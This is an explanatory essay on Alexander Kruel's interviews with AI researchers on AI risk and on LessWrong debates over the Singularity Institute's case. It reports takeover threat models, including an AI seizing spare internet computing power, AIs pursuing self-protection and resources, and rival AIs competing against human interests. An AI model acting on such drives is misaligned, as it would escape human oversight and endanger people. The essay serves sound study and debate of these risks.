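# Alexander Kruel's interviews with AI researchers on AI risk (2011–2013) and his critiques of the Singularity Institute

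## The Singularity Institute's claims and Kruel's challenge of 2010

Alexander Kruel is a German critic and former donor of the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. Between 2011 and 2013 he emailed AI researchers a standard set of questions and published the replies on LessWrong, a community forum on rationality and AI, where he posted as XiXiDu. He asked them for the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of human-level AI, meaning AI about as capable as people. He also asked about the danger from "badly done" AI, his phrase for a general AI that can modify itself and is not provably non-dangerous. The interviews came out of a dispute Kruel started in August 2010 over whether an outsider had good reason to believe the Institute's claims.

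Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Institute in 2000 and later founded LessWrong. Texts from the period call the Institute SIAI or SI, and in 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It was tiny in 2010. One commenter put its yearly budget at about half a million dollars, and a donor who was "only upper middle class" reported covering more than 3% of that year's operating costs. Much of its support came from LessWrong readers. Kruel was one of them, and he donated even though he said he lacked the education to judge the case for donating.

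### The argument

The Institute's case lay scattered over hundreds of posts and a long debate, which was part of Kruel's complaint. Its skeleton is short:

1. Human-level AI is possible. Brains are physical systems, so other physical systems can do what they do. Supporters cited an estimate by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom that the technology to emulate a whole brain could exist around 2030–2050. Yudkowsky expected a superintelligence in one to ten decades, probably nearer one.
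2. It could improve quickly. An AI that can program could work on its own design, and each improvement would make the next easier (recursive self-improvement). The hypothesis that this would carry it far beyond human ability in a short time is called the intelligence explosion, or on LessWrong "going FOOM".
3. It would not share human values by default. Very few of the goals a machine could have include human welfare, and a machine with almost any goal has a use for more resources. The stock example is an AI that turns everything, people included, into paperclips. The remedy is friendly AI, which acts in keeping with human values, and ideally provably friendly AI, for which there is a proof that it will.
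4. So the work deserves donations ahead of other causes. An uncontrolled AI is an existential risk, a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Bostrom had calculated that, on a utilitarian count of future lives, cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth delaying the settlement of space by more than 10 million years. Hardly anyone else was working on the problem, so a dollar would go further there.

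### Two versions of Kruel's post

*Should I believe what the SIAI claims?* exists in two versions. The text now online dates from 6 January 2011, when Kruel touched up the wording, left the conclusions alone, and noted that he would have deleted the post had it not drawn over 500 comments. Parts of the August 2010 original survive because commenters copied them into their replies. They include a list of claims that Kruel felt unable to judge:

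- that superhuman AI of a runaway, "God-like" kind is possible;
- that advanced molecular nanotechnology, which such an AI could use to do harm, is possible;
- that growth would be exponential, as against a slow development over many centuries;
- that it is worth spending most of one's resources on a future whose likelihood he could not assess;
- that Yudkowsky and the Institute are the right people, and the only ones, to lead the work.

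For someone in that position, he wrote, it was unreasonable "to put all my eggs in one basket".

The revised text omits the list but keeps the request for evidence. Kruel described a framework of estimates that support one another, a "castle in the air", and asked for the data underneath. He saw no peer review or third-party examination. He argued that a movement asking for considerable sums needs more than conclusions that agree with each other, because good fiction is consistent too. He did not call the hypothesis of superhuman AI false.

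Kruel's example was the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which Yudkowsky had defended at length on LessWrong. It holds that every possible outcome of a measurement occurs in some branch of reality. Kruel argued that even if this were the only sensible interpretation, most people would not consider it certain enough to base further speculation on, and he thought the same was true of superhuman AI. He also asked why better-known people who understood the subject, such as the economist Robin Hanson and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, were not giving all they could to the Institute.

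Kruel's revision addressed some of the criticism. The original had used the phrase "exponential evolving" to describe AI. Yudkowsky objected that the Institute claimed neither exponential growth nor anything to do with natural selection, and Kruel removed both words. He also removed a mention of the science-fiction writer Charles Stross, whom several commenters thought a poor authority, and the suggestion that the Institute wanted a monopoly. Carl Shulman, a commenter close to the Institute's staff, had called the monopoly suggestion "just a weird claim" and said the staff cheered when academics such as the philosopher David Chalmers wrote on the subject.

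### "Did you do the reading?"

Yudkowsky first asked whether Kruel had read the posts on many-worlds. If Kruel had not, Yudkowsky saw little to discuss. If he had and still could not see that the interpretation was right, Yudkowsky thought the real question was what a person who cannot follow the arguments should believe about the Institute. When others protested that this response picked on the weakest part of Kruel's post, Yudkowsky asked critics to name a single point and show where the existing argument for it fails.

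He had some grounds for asking, since Kruel admitted in the thread that he had put the post together in about ten minutes from old comments and had never read up on the Institute's programme. But a commenter, whom Kruel thanked for the best reply so far, pointed out a flaw in the test. A reader without training in physics could be given made-up claims about quantum mechanics and would have no way to tell. Doing the reading does not help that reader much, but knowing how people who can check the argument judge it does.

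On AI itself, Yudkowsky referred Kruel to his own written debate with Hanson on the intelligence explosion. Hanson had taken part in the whole debate and remained unpersuaded; he titled one of his closing essays "What Core Argument?". Shulman reported that Hanson put the chance of a small group's AI suddenly taking over the world at about 1%, and the chance of existential catastrophe from AI of any kind at between 1% and 50%. So Hanson rejected the Institute's central scenario but still thought the risk was worth working on.

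Shulman also attributed other experts' silence to the stigma around the topic. He gave the example of Chalmers, who put the chance of human-level AI by 2100 at somewhat over one half and thought an intelligence explosion quite likely to follow, but would probably not have spoken about it for a long time if the Institute had not invited him to its conference. Shulman also cited a survey of participants at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks, in which the median estimate was 19% for human extinction by 2100 and 5% for extinction through AI. Another commenter replied that people who attend such a conference already worry more than most. Kruel said he might write to some experts himself, which he did from 2011 on.

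The best attempt at direct evidence came from the commenter gwern, who asked what Kruel would accept and gave two examples. Chess programs were by then rated about 400 points above Garry Kasparov at his peak, and an evolutionary algorithm had designed a working circuit with parts that no engineer could explain. Kruel conceded that this came closer than any other reply, but he saw no route from chess to overpowering humanity. The commenter soreff offered a small piece of evidence for Kruel's side. An optimising compiler (a program that translates code and makes it run faster) can be run on its own code, but the gains dwindle almost at once. Gwern answered that a compiler must preserve exactly what the code does, a limit that an AI redesigning itself would not have. I would call the exchange a draw. The examples show that machines can surpass people at particular tasks and that self-improvement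 can stall, but they don't establish how far a general AI would get.

### Chains and webs

An anonymous commenter restated Kruel's castle-in-the-air objection in terms of probability. The commenter said the Institute's claims depend on long chains of reasoning, and asked whether each step was so close to certain that the product of their probabilities was also close to certain.

The case for donating can be treated as five claims, all of them necessary: human-level AI will arrive, it will far surpass humans, it will be dangerous by default, research done now can change that, and the Singularity Institute can do that research. If the claims are independent and each has an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A reader who considers each claim 80% likely should therefore think the conclusion is probably wrong. If each claim is 95% likely, the combined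 chance is 77%, and if each is 50% likely, it is 3%.

Yudkowsky denied that the argument was structured this way. He said the intelligence explosion was the conclusion of many "disjunctive" lines of reasoning, any one of which was enough to support it. For example, if human-level AI could come from emulating brains, borrowing principles from neuroscience or programming from scratch, and each route independently had a 40% chance of success, the chance that at least one would work is 1 − (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6), or about 78%. Each additional line of argument therefore raises the probability.

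He also held that the main claims were "antipredictions", statements that sound bold only because people start from narrow expectations based on humans. Human speed is only one of the speeds at which a mind could run, so expecting AI to think at a different speed assumes very little. Most possible minds are not friendly, so expecting an arbitrary one to be unfriendly also assumes little. On this view, the long arguments are needed only to answer objections. The commenter rwallace replied that most possible minds are neither friendly nor unfriendly, and that fast progress is limited by a general form of Amdahl's law, under which speeding up one part of a process helps only until the other parts become the bottleneck. So an AI that thinks a thousand times faster still has to wait for its experiments and its hardware.

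The multiplication objection works where every step is necessary, but it needs two corrections. First, necessary steps are often not independent, so each probability should be estimated assuming the earlier steps hold. For instance, AI is more likely to be dangerous if it is far beyond human ability. Second, alternative routes can share a weak point. If the three routes above all depend on one assumption with a 50% chance of being true, the 78% falls to 39%. Yudkowsky's answer addresses the claims that AI would be fast and unfriendly. It doesn't address the last two steps, that research can help and that this Institute can do it, though the case for donating depends on them as much as on the others.

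A low combined probability does not end the argument either. In a related thread, one sceptic of the intelligence explosion estimated a 30% chance that at least one of the first few dozen AI take-offs would be sudden, a 10% chance that it would happen without safeguards, and a 10% chance that it would then go wrong. The sceptic called the resulting 0.3% risk "completely unacceptable".

### What a donor is owed

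On whether donors should split their money among charities, Yudkowsky argued roughly that they should discount each cause by the probability that its claims are true, then give everything to the one with the highest expected benefit per extra dollar. By this reasoning, each dollar moved to a charity where it does less good is a loss, and a small donor gives too little to change which charity comes out ahead. Diversifying protects an investor's savings, but it doesn't help a charity's beneficiaries.

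The expected-value reasoning is correct, and Kruel said he had never disputed it. If he had only enough food for ten of a hundred babies, he would not divide it among all of them. He was asking whether the babies were real or puppets. Deciding by expected value requires a probability, and he could not find one.

In a later exchange with Kruel, another commenter assumed a 1% chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century, and that spending $10 million a year would cut that risk by a tenth. Over the century, that would be $1 billion to save about a million expected lives, or $1,000 a life, on a par with the best conventional charities. (The commenter underestimated the lives saved. A tenth of 1% of the 6.9 billion people then alive is nearly 7 million, or about $145 a life.) Kruel answered that "let's assume" was his problem, since he could not just make up the 1%, and pointed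 to published estimates of the danger from asteroids for comparison. The reply was that asteroid risk is easy to estimate, because asteroids have stable orbits and past impacts are recorded on the Moon, but that nothing comparable could exist for a machine nobody had built, so people have to state the probabilities they actually hold and reason from there.

That reasonably explains why figures as good as those for asteroids were unavailable, but not why the Institute could not publish the figures it did hold, with the reasons for them. Kruel ended up requesting this in an introductory paper, along with the variables, the decision procedure, and references to people unconnected with the Institute. Some commenters under *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?* thought even that unreasonable. They said the reasoning was all in the archives, and that a demand to "justify yourselves" achieved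 nothing unless it identified a gap in that reasoning. HughRistik disagreed, arguing that an organisation that asks people for money owes them a justification at several levels of detail, even if that means repeating itself a lot.

HughRistik had the better argument. The Institute had a short statement of its position on its website, but even Vladimir Nesov, who regularly defended its views, had only found it through a direct link. Yudkowsky apologised once he learned that Kruel was a donor, and wrote the point-by-point reply that contains most of his arguments above.

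### multifoliaterose's posts

The LessWrong user multifoliaterose continued the dispute in a series of four posts that month. *Existential Risk and Public Relations* (2010) argued that speakers who seem hard to believe put people off the whole subject, so the Institute's staff should not voice controversial views without abundant evidence. Its chief example was Yudkowsky's suggestion that his work was worth more to humanity than almost anyone else's. Commenters objected that donors were bound to ask him about the value of his work, and that pretending to be less confident than one is is a form of lying. Another noted that anyone who counts all possible future people will rank work on existential risk very high, so part of the dispute was about ethics rather than evidence.

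Kruel said the criticism began earlier in 2010, when Yudkowsky deleted a post by the user Roko. In the August thread, he said he had really been asking about the reaction to that episode. A commenter under *Existential Risk and Public Relations* wrote that the affair had significantly lowered their estimate of the Institute's chances of success.

In another post, on 17 August, multifoliaterose asked for a numerical comparison of the risks from AI, nuclear war, asteroids and other dangers. Donors would need such a comparison, but the Institute had not published one. multifoliaterose agreed that runaway AI deserved priority if it really was one to ten decades away, but saw no good reason to assign that a high probability. Nesov thought the date mattered less. He argued that the future will not suit human values unless someone works out what those values are and builds them in, and that this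 holds even if it takes a thousand years.

One commenter assumed that one percentage point of existential risk is as bad as a delay of 10 million years. A disaster that sets humanity back 10,000 years is then as bad as a thousandth of a percentage point of existential risk, and cutting the chance of that disaster by ten percentage points is worth as much as cutting existential risk by a ten-thousandth of a percentage point. By that measure, most lesser catastrophes matter very little. multifoliaterose replied that the worry was about disasters from which technology never recovers, which the calculation leaves out.

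By October multifoliaterose was calling the series a failure of communication. *Reflections on a Personal Public Relations Failure* maintained that the concerns were sincere but admitted to mistakes that had damaged credibility with the people the posts were meant to reach. In a February 2014 note on *Existential Risk and Public Relations*, multifoliaterose wrote that the post had drawn on a somewhat unrepresentative picture of the Institute, that the concerns were legitimate but less important than they had seemed at the time, and that the criticisms did not apply to MIRI as it then stood.

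## How the interviews were run and criticised, 2011–2013

### Asking John Baez

Kruel wanted to hear from people who could check the Institute's arguments and had no ties to it. In early 2011 he thought he had found one. The mathematician John Baez was about to publish an interview with Yudkowsky on his blog, although Baez himself worried more about climate change than about AI. In the LessWrong thread *John Baez Interview with astrophysicist Gregory Benford*, Kruel complained that there was "literally no valuable third-party critique" and asked Baez to write one. Failing that, he wanted a yes or no: if someone were going to donate $100,000 and Baez could pick the charity, would he pick the Institute? Kruel's own answer was no. He thought it had enough money and did not disclose how it spent it. (Other commenters pointed him to its public accounts.)

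Baez replied that he had read most of the material and had been interested in the subject since about 1980. Kruel thought that either there was no strong case for risks from AI, or a world-class mathematician had failed to understand it after 30 years.

Baez had at least a third option, which was to follow the argument, give it some weight and still do something else. His later answers come close to that. Kruel reported in *John Baez on Charity* that Baez, when pressed to name a charity, chose Médecins Sans Frontières. Baez granted that some riskier charity probably offered more expected good, but he had not put in the work to find one he trusted. He added that maximising expected value suits small bets made many times better than a large bet made once. Commenters objected that anyone who chooses consistently is maximising the expected value of something, which can include a dislike of risk.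 Baez answered in another thread, *John Baez Interviews with Eliezer (Parts 2 and 3)*, that the theorem behind this assumes a known list of options that the chooser can rank, which a person changing careers doesn't have. He was changing careers himself, and said that interviewing Yudkowsky had helped him decide against environmentalism "in the customary sense".

By then Kruel was asking other well-known people similar questions. The economist Tyler Cowen referred him to books. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and the novelist Greg Egan both named Médecins Sans Frontières, as Baez had. Few of those he asked let him publish their replies, and he complained that most of them "accept the arguments but continue to ignore them". A choice of charity depends on trust and attitudes to risk as well as on how likely a catastrophe is, so in his interviews with AI researchers Kruel got closer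 to the question by asking about the likelihood directly.

### The letters and the replies

Kruel wrote to Marvin Minsky first, after posting a draft of the letter on LessWrong for correction. Minsky never replied. *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* (Gyrodiot, 2020) reproduces the standard email Kruel settled on. In it he said that he wanted to estimate "the academic awareness and perception of risks from AI", that he was neither a journalist nor an academic, and that he was conducting an informal interview for a community blog. He asked permission to publish, offered further reading, and listed the people he had already interviewed.

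Most of the recipients were academic AI researchers. Kruel said he was also approaching companies, the US military research agency DARPA, and teams like the one behind Watson, IBM's quiz-playing program. LessWrong readers suggested some names. One reader admitted to being afraid of Abram Demski, a doctoral student who wrote brilliant comments on the forum but still took paid work on a self-improving AI, so Kruel interviewed him. In all, 36 people answered under their own names, including a few from outside the field, such as the mathematician Timothy Gowers and the historian Richard Carrier.

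Jürgen Schmidhuber's answers appeared on 15 June 2011 and Michael Littman's on 19 December 2011. Kruel also published four numbered rounds with several respondents each, the fourth on 19 January 2012. The first three most likely date from the weeks before that. Nils Nilsson, a founder of the field, recommended an October 2011 article in round two, so his replies cannot date from June, when Schmidhuber's appeared. The series continued into 2013. Gyrodiot lists six later or separate interviews, covering eight people, that never appeared on LessWrong. In *Experts' Answers to Kruel's Questions on the Risks of AI*, the Icelandic institute IIIM advertised one of these, with Kristinn Thórisson and John Laird, as having helped to dispel "concerns and misconceptions about AI".

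Kruel also published refusals. In *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI* he paraphrased four anonymous replies and reported that most of the experts he had written to had not responded. He published the first round of interviews with eleven more replies from people who declined to answer or to be named. One was "a roboticist and not a futurist". Another worked for a company that forbade such interviews, and a third approved of asking experts for probabilities but did not feel well enough informed to give any.

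### Three versions of the questions

The questions changed a good deal between June 2011 and the final list.

| Subject | Schmidhuber, June 2011 | "Human-level" set, rounds one and two | Final six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of human-level AI | No question | 10%/50%/90% years for "roughly human-level machine intelligence" | The same three years for AI that roughly matches or beats people, "perhaps unevenly", in four named skills: science, mathematics, engineering and programming |
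| Progress beyond it | No question | No question | How much harder is it to build something substantially better? Will AI ever overwhelmingly outperform humans at academic research? |
| Fast self-improvement | Chance that human-level or lesser AI makes itself massively superhuman within hours or days | Chance for human-level AI within hours, days or five years, given a fast internet connection | The same periods, starting from roughly professional competence |
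| Extinction | Chance that "badly done AI" wipes us out | Chance of extinction from "badly done AI", with the term defined | Chance of extinction within 100 years from self-modifying AI that is not provably non-dangerous |
| Safety work | Is it important to make AI provably friendly first? | The same, plus how much money the problem needs | How important is it to research the risks first? |
| Other matters | Awareness among researchers; comparison with other existential risks | The same, plus a milestone that would put human-level AI within five years | None |

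*Q&A with Michael Littman on risks from AI* shows that Littman had already received a version of the middle set of questions in December. Its question on self-improvement specifies a human-level AI with a "100 Gigabit" connection.

The term "human-level" caused the most trouble. Pat Hayes, in round one, would not give a date because he did not think intelligence could be measured on a single scale. Peter Bentley, in round two, called the term largely meaningless. Nilsson replaced it with his own test, the point at which machines can do about 80% of human jobs as well as people. One commenter said that science fiction leads people who hear the term to picture a humanlike machine and criticise that. They suggested naming some skills instead and adding "perhaps unevenly", since an AI could be far better than people at one task and worse at another. Kruel eventually did both. When he named the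 skills in round three, a reader thought the answers were much better, although Pei Wang, a respondent, still used his own definition.

When Kruel posted a template for comment, Luke Muehlhauser, the Singularity Institute's executive director, replied with a rewrite containing six questions. Kruel's final six questions kept their order and most of their wording. Muehlhauser cut the comparison with other dangers because AI experts are unlikely to be experts on those, and the milestone question because it had produced nothing useful. He kept the term "human-level machine intelligence" so that the answers could be compared with a survey by the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Kruel instead used a list of skills, which was clearer but made that comparison harder. He also left out Muehlhauser's invitation to answer "never".

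The extinction question needed a repair that it only half received. A commenter pointed out that the draft could mean the overall chance that such an AI kills everyone, or the chance that it does so once somebody has built one. The two are related by

P(extinction by AI) = P(such an AI is built) × P(extinction by AI | such an AI is built).

Kruel's final question asks for the chance of extinction "within 100 years", which sounds like the overall chance, but the formula he added after it makes the question conditional on someone building the AI. A respondent who sees a 20% chance that someone builds it this century, and a 10% chance of extinction if so, should answer 2% on the first reading and 10% on the second. Two respondents who give the same figure could therefore disagree about the risk by a factor of five.

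The phrase "provably friendly" was still in the questions in round three. One critic doubted that researchers would know what it meant, and admitted to not knowing either after reading several LessWrong posts on the subject. Another wanted Kruel to present the danger as a hypothesis, asking researchers to suppose that in 100 years people can build an AI that improves itself far beyond human ability, and to say how important it would be to make it safe first. Kruel thought this invited only one answer, much like asking experts how important their lives are to them. He wanted to learn whether they accepted the hypothesis. The critic replied that the existing question already mixed the hypothesis with the importance of safety, and that Kruel should ask about each separately.

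Kruel's solution was to ask how important it is to *research* the risks. More people could answer this final version, but a yes to it supports the Institute less than a yes to the earlier one would have. A researcher can favour studying the risks of any new technology and still think the Institute's programme of proofs is hopeless.

At the suggestion of the commenter Steve Rayhawk, Kruel also planned to ask how familiar respondents were with formal designs such as the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites its own code once it has proved that the change is useful. Rayhawk wanted to see whether opinions on risk correlated with knowledge of these designs. He also hoped the question would give pause to respondents who pictured only ordinary machine-learning programs, which plainly could not redesign themselves. He conceded that the question was leading and that a scientific survey would have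 to vary it experimentally. Others thought it would work as a password, and a bad one, because even open-minded machine-learning researchers found some of these designs silly. Muehlhauser left the question out of his rewrite.

### What the critics feared

The most practical objection was that the letters could do harm. It came up as early as June 2011, when Kruel offered to send Schmidhuber a follow-up question and remarked that the worst outcome would be a refusal. A commenter thought there was a worse one: Schmidhuber might close his mind. Unsolicited emails from a layman might be the first thing a researcher ever heard about AI risk, and a short email can carry little argument and little authority. The commenter preferred to wait for Nick Bostrom's academic book on the subject, then expected the next year. (*Superintelligence* came out in 2014.)

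Paul Christiano, later a prominent AI safety researcher, made a similar point when commenting on round two. He saw value in learning what researchers thought, but expected the question about an AI improving itself within hours to make Kruel "seem uninformed". He feared the interviews would mainly make researchers less receptive to serious arguments. He advised asking fewer and less loaded questions, and thinking more between rounds. Kruel answered that the Institute knew what his emails looked like and that he asked it for help with difficult replies.

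Reactions in the interviews were mixed. Hayes called the idea of extinction through AI ludicrous, and Bentley found the discussion "a little silly". But Brandon Rohrer praised the specific wording of some questions, and David Plaisted said he had long had such questions himself. Kruel also reported that an unnamed professor had decided to research risks from AI after hearing from him. These responses do not show whether the letters put off people who never wrote back.

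Another commenter objected that the respondents did not know the strongest argument for AI risk. Everyone in round two except Nilsson, the commenter thought, seemed unaware of Steve Omohundro's paper *The Basic AI Drives*, which argues that AIs with very different goals would all tend to protect themselves and acquire resources. On this view, their answers about extinction were not very informative. Kruel replied that he had asked respondents about friendly AI afterwards and that many knew the idea. One respondent was surprised that none of the questions mentioned paperclips. Kruel also doubted that Omohundro's paper would change their minds, since it had not convinced him.

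The reply shows that some respondents knew the Institute's case, but not which ones. Demski's contributions to LessWrong make his familiarity obvious, but readers have to guess from the published answers whether most of the others knew it.

The bluntest criticism came in a later thread, where a commenter who approved of seeking outside views said that Kruel did not understand the Institute's claims and wrote to researchers "in a style that looks crankish". Another found some questions "cringe-inducing" but liked the series anyway. Kruel pointed out that he had asked for feedback before writing to anyone, that he had never claimed to speak for the Institute, and that Muehlhauser had listed the interviews among useful tasks for volunteers in September 2011. He thought nobody could ask a lot of researchers about this subject without sounding a bit wacky, and that the alternatives were to tell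 them to read Yudkowsky's collected posts, which they had no reason to do, or to take Yudkowsky's word for it. Kruel was right that the Institute had every chance to stop or correct him, which is a good answer to the charge of recklessness but doesn't make the early questions any better.

Some of the hostility came from LessWrong and was directed at the researchers. One respondent's remark, posted under round two, read "You asked, I answered, they think I'm an idiot." A commenter there asked Kruel to discourage negative comments that merely repeated standard LessWrong arguments. In round three, William Uther mentioned programs that write other programs, and a reader replied that these already exist and are called compilers. Another reader was "sick of the complete lack of charity" towards people who almost certainly knew more about the technical questions. The first reader said the compiler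 comment had been a joke.

### Attitudes or evidence?

A sceptic commenting under Schmidhuber's interview asked what such surveys were good for, guessing that experts in 1960 would have expected human-level AI by about 1980 and that taxi drivers might do better. Someone replied that Kruel was conducting "an attitudes survey, not a fact-finding mission", which matches the wording of his email. The reply partly answers the objection, because a record of what researchers believe is worth having even if they are wrong.

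Kruel did not keep to that purpose, however, and used the answers as evidence about the danger. He compared AI risk to climate change, where he sided with the experts because he lacked the time to check the data. He said he did the same with AI, while still giving the Institute's side some weight. He also wanted to influence the researchers. He argued that if he wrote to everyone, whoever had the crucial insight would at least have heard of the risks and might think twice. Because the emails were meant to make researchers think about the danger, they were a poor way to measure how much the researchers had thought about it before.

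The series has further weaknesses as a survey. Kruel wrote to people he or LessWrong readers had heard of, rather than to a random sample. In June 2011 he reported that most had not replied but gave no number, so readers cannot work out the response rate or tell whether those who did not reply were more or less worried than those who did. Researchers who specialise in general AI may also lean towards early dates. A commenter recalled a survey at a general AI conference in which predictions peaked within the respondents' own careers and then fell sharply, as if they thought AI would come from their own approach or not at all.

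The answers were not independent either, because Kruel's email listed earlier interviewees, whose replies anyone could read online. Bentley wrote that he agreed with Hayes, and Rohrer enjoyed reading the other responses before sending his own. The wording of the questions also changed, so a difference between an answer from June 2011 and one from 2012 may reflect the question. The series is best read as a collection of individual opinions, and an average of its figures would mean very little.

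The dispute over method reached the LessWrong wiki, where Kruel had created the page *Interview Series On Risks From AI*. For a time the page described the series as "unreflective, poorly thought-out". The editor who added those words accused Kruel in the edit note of taking "no care" to avoid questions that would make respondents disdain the subject. The next edit removed the words, with a note that the community had helped to refine the questions. The surviving history does not identify either editor. Kruel defended himself on the talk page, preserved as LessWrong Wiki's *Talk:Interview series on risks from AI*. The charge of "no care" was wrong, because he had asked the forum for corrections to both the letter to Minsky and the later template, and had changed the questions both times. He also insisted that the questions were "neutral and to the point", which is fair to the final six but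 not to the earlier versions, in which any self-modifying AI without a safety proof counted as "badly done".

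## What the researchers answered, and how it looks in 2026

### Dates and odds

*Kruel AI Interviews*, a summary by AI Impacts, a group that collects AI forecasts, counts 37 respondents, which is one more than the number who answered under their own names. Twenty of them gave years for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of human-level AI, and their median answers were 2025, 2035 and 2070. Most respondents seem to have found human extinction through AI implausible.

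The medians leave out nearly half the people Kruel interviewed. Seven of the other 17 gave enough detail for a dataset that MIRI kept, but some gave no years at all because they rejected the question, and those included several of the people least worried about AI. For extinction, AI Impacts offers no median, only a selection of answers. Eight respondents give an idea of the range:

| Respondent | 10% | 50% | 90% | Extinction | What the answer refers to |
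|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg | 2018 | 2028 | 2050 | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" | Extinction within about a year of human-level AI |
| Nils Nilsson | 2030 | 2050 | 2100 | 0.01% | AI that does about 80% of human jobs as well as people; extinction this century |
| Brandon Rohrer | 2032 | 2052 | 2072 | Under 1% | Extinction given badly done AI, no deadline |
| Tim Finin | In 20 years | In 100 years | In 200 years | 0.1% | As for Rohrer |
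| Pat Hayes | None | None | None | Zero | Rejected "human-level" as a measure |
| Pei Wang | 2020 | 2030 | 2050 | Declined to give a probability | AI that works on the same principles as people, not necessarily with the same abilities |
| J. Storrs Hall | 2020 | 2030 | 2040 | "Unlikely but not inconceivable" | AI as good as people at science, mathematics, engineering and programming |
| Abram Demski | 2017 | 2027 | 2062 | 0.1% | AI at the level of an adult; extinction if such an AI is also badly done |

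The extinction estimates aren't directly comparable, because Legg's covers about a year, Nilsson's runs to 2100 and the rest have no deadline. The dates are easier to compare, because all are conditional on no catastrophe interrupting progress. They still vary widely, with Finin's date for a 50% chance some 80 years later than Wang's and Hall's. Nobody claimed much precision. Rohrer called his own answers "wild-ass guesses", and Demski doubled and halved his dates within minutes of writing them down.

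### Worried about AI, doubtful about the remedy

Legg had written a doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence, won a $10,000 prize from the Singularity Institute, and co-founded the AI company DeepMind. He ranked AI as the greatest risk of the century, with an engineered pathogen a close second, and thought the problem needed much more money. But he had little faith in working out safety before building the AI. Researchers did not agree on what intelligence was or how a human-level AI would work, so he expected any abstract analysis of its safety to be "very shaky". One reader objected that people can identify a range of safe designs without building anything, then explore only within that range. That is true, but it helps only if the range includes the design somebody eventually builds, and in 2011 nobody knew what that would be.

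On the intelligence explosion, Legg expected the people who understood the system to take the first step past human level, and the machine to take only later ones. He thought progress after that could be very fast, or that rising complexity could make each gain harder than the last. He also thought raising the alarm could be dangerous, because if mainstream researchers began to worry, companies and governments might "secretly panic" and start an arms race.

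In *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, Schmidhuber called the chance of a jump to superhuman intelligence within hours or days high "for the next few decades", partly because he thought his own work on self-rewriting programs was close to achieving it. He put the chance of AI wiping people out at "low for the next few months". He considered attempts to ensure that only provably friendly AIs exist doomed. Once someone published working code that accepts any goal, he expected many users to give it goals of their own, some of which would conflict with human interests. Competition for resources would then decide which AIs multiply, and the survivors would define what counts as good.

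A commenter was shocked that Schmidhuber had not drawn the obvious conclusion that nobody should publish such code. Yudkowsky had raised the same issue with Demski some years before the interview, asking whether he would publish a correct logic for reasoning machines if he found one. Demski said yes, which ended the prospect of their working together. However, secrecy only delays Schmidhuber's scenario if other people can rediscover the method. Another commenter saw a tension between a jump that takes hours and a long competition among many AIs, because the first AI to make the jump might win before the others existed. That depends on how much an AI can do in the physical world within hours, which Schmidhuber did not discuss.

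### Rejecting the premise

Hayes, Bentley and William Uther thought the questions rested on a mistake. All three objected to "human-level" as a measure. Uther said that AI already beat the best people at chess, but no robot could clean up a child's messy bedroom.

They also doubted that a machine would want anything. Hayes pictured a superintelligent machine as an "unworldly boffin" that answers questions and has no ambitions. Uther said most researchers were building tools, and that an off switch would deal with most machines that ran amok. Bentley wished the field were on track to build something as clever as a frog, and feared only stupid AI that people relied on too much.

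A reader replied to Hayes that an AI indifferent to people is what the Institute meant by "unfriendly", and that even a boffin would grab resources to answer a hard question. Another reader thought software need not "want" an answer. They disagreed about whether an AI would pursue its task by every available means or only perform the operations it was built for. The point about measurement doesn't settle that. A machine could be hopeless at tidying bedrooms and still be dangerous if it was good enough at programming or biology.

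Uther had a better argument against a sudden jump. A research lab with 50 people is arguably smarter than any one person, yet labs have not set off a runaway process by designing ever smarter labs. He also thought people might already be close to the best possible problem solvers for the resources they use. Hall's answers contain a reply to the first point. He said one could go beyond a human-level AI by making 20,000 copies and organising them like Google or Apple, which nobody can do with a lab. But he did not think this would transform research, because much of science is limited by experiments and data rather than by cleverness.

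### Education and testing instead of proof

Wang and Hall both expected human-level AI around 2030 and both rejected provable friendliness. Wang said that only mathematical statements can be proved. He argued that an adaptive AI's behaviour depends on its experience as well as its design, so people would have to educate it to be friendly, and education can't guarantee the result. He added that nobody asked the Wright brothers to prove an aeroplane safe before they built one. Hall compared the demand to requiring a proof from a baby's DNA that the child will never sin. He favoured ordinary quality assurance and testing, and thought AI would cause extinction only as part of a military doomsday device.

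The aeroplane comparison leaves out the Institute's main worry, that an AI disaster might leave no survivors. Engineers made flying safer by studying crashes, which they could do only because someone was left to study them. In response to Hall's comparison with a child, a reader thought people should ask for evidence that the child is not a sociopath, since an AI that sometimes lies or cheats is tolerable if it feels something like remorse. That is a much weaker requirement than proof, and closer to what Hall's testing might supply.

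Other respondents were calm mainly because human-level AI seemed far off. Paul Cohen put the chance of extinction near zero "from where I sit today", but was sure a machine able to understand what it read would become vastly more productive than people within days, weeks or months. David Plaisted expected people to be worried enough to take safeguards. AI Impacts also quotes Peter Gacs, who put the chance of extinction near 1%, and Kevin Korb, who saw every prospect of an AI that behaves reasonably towards people. Michael Dyer disagreed with nearly everyone. He was certain humans would lose their dominance, and thought they would avoid extinction only if "our robot masters decide to keep some of us around".

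### Two calculations

Demski was one of the few to show how he reached a probability. He described one route to extinction, with five conditions:

- the AI has or forms long-term goals (0.1);
- it has not been socialised (0.1);
- it finds spare computing power on the internet (0.9);
- its goal implies human extinction (0.5);
- it has no equally capable peers (0.1).

The product is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.00045, or 0.045%. The first published result was ten times lower because it included an extra factor of 0.1, which a reader caught. Demski then rounded up to 0.001 to allow for other routes.

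He distrusted the result himself. He had first learned about the subject from Yudkowsky's writings, so he started from the idea that AI was terribly risky and looked for reasons to lower the figure. Listing factors that reduce a risk and multiplying them always shrinks the estimate, and he was not sure the pattern reflected anything real. The figure is also very sensitive to the three conditions he rated at 0.1. If each is 0.5 instead, the product is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 5.6%, which is 125 times higher. The last condition also isn't strictly necessary because, as Demski noted, a world with many such AIs is still in danger if most of them have goals that are bad for people.

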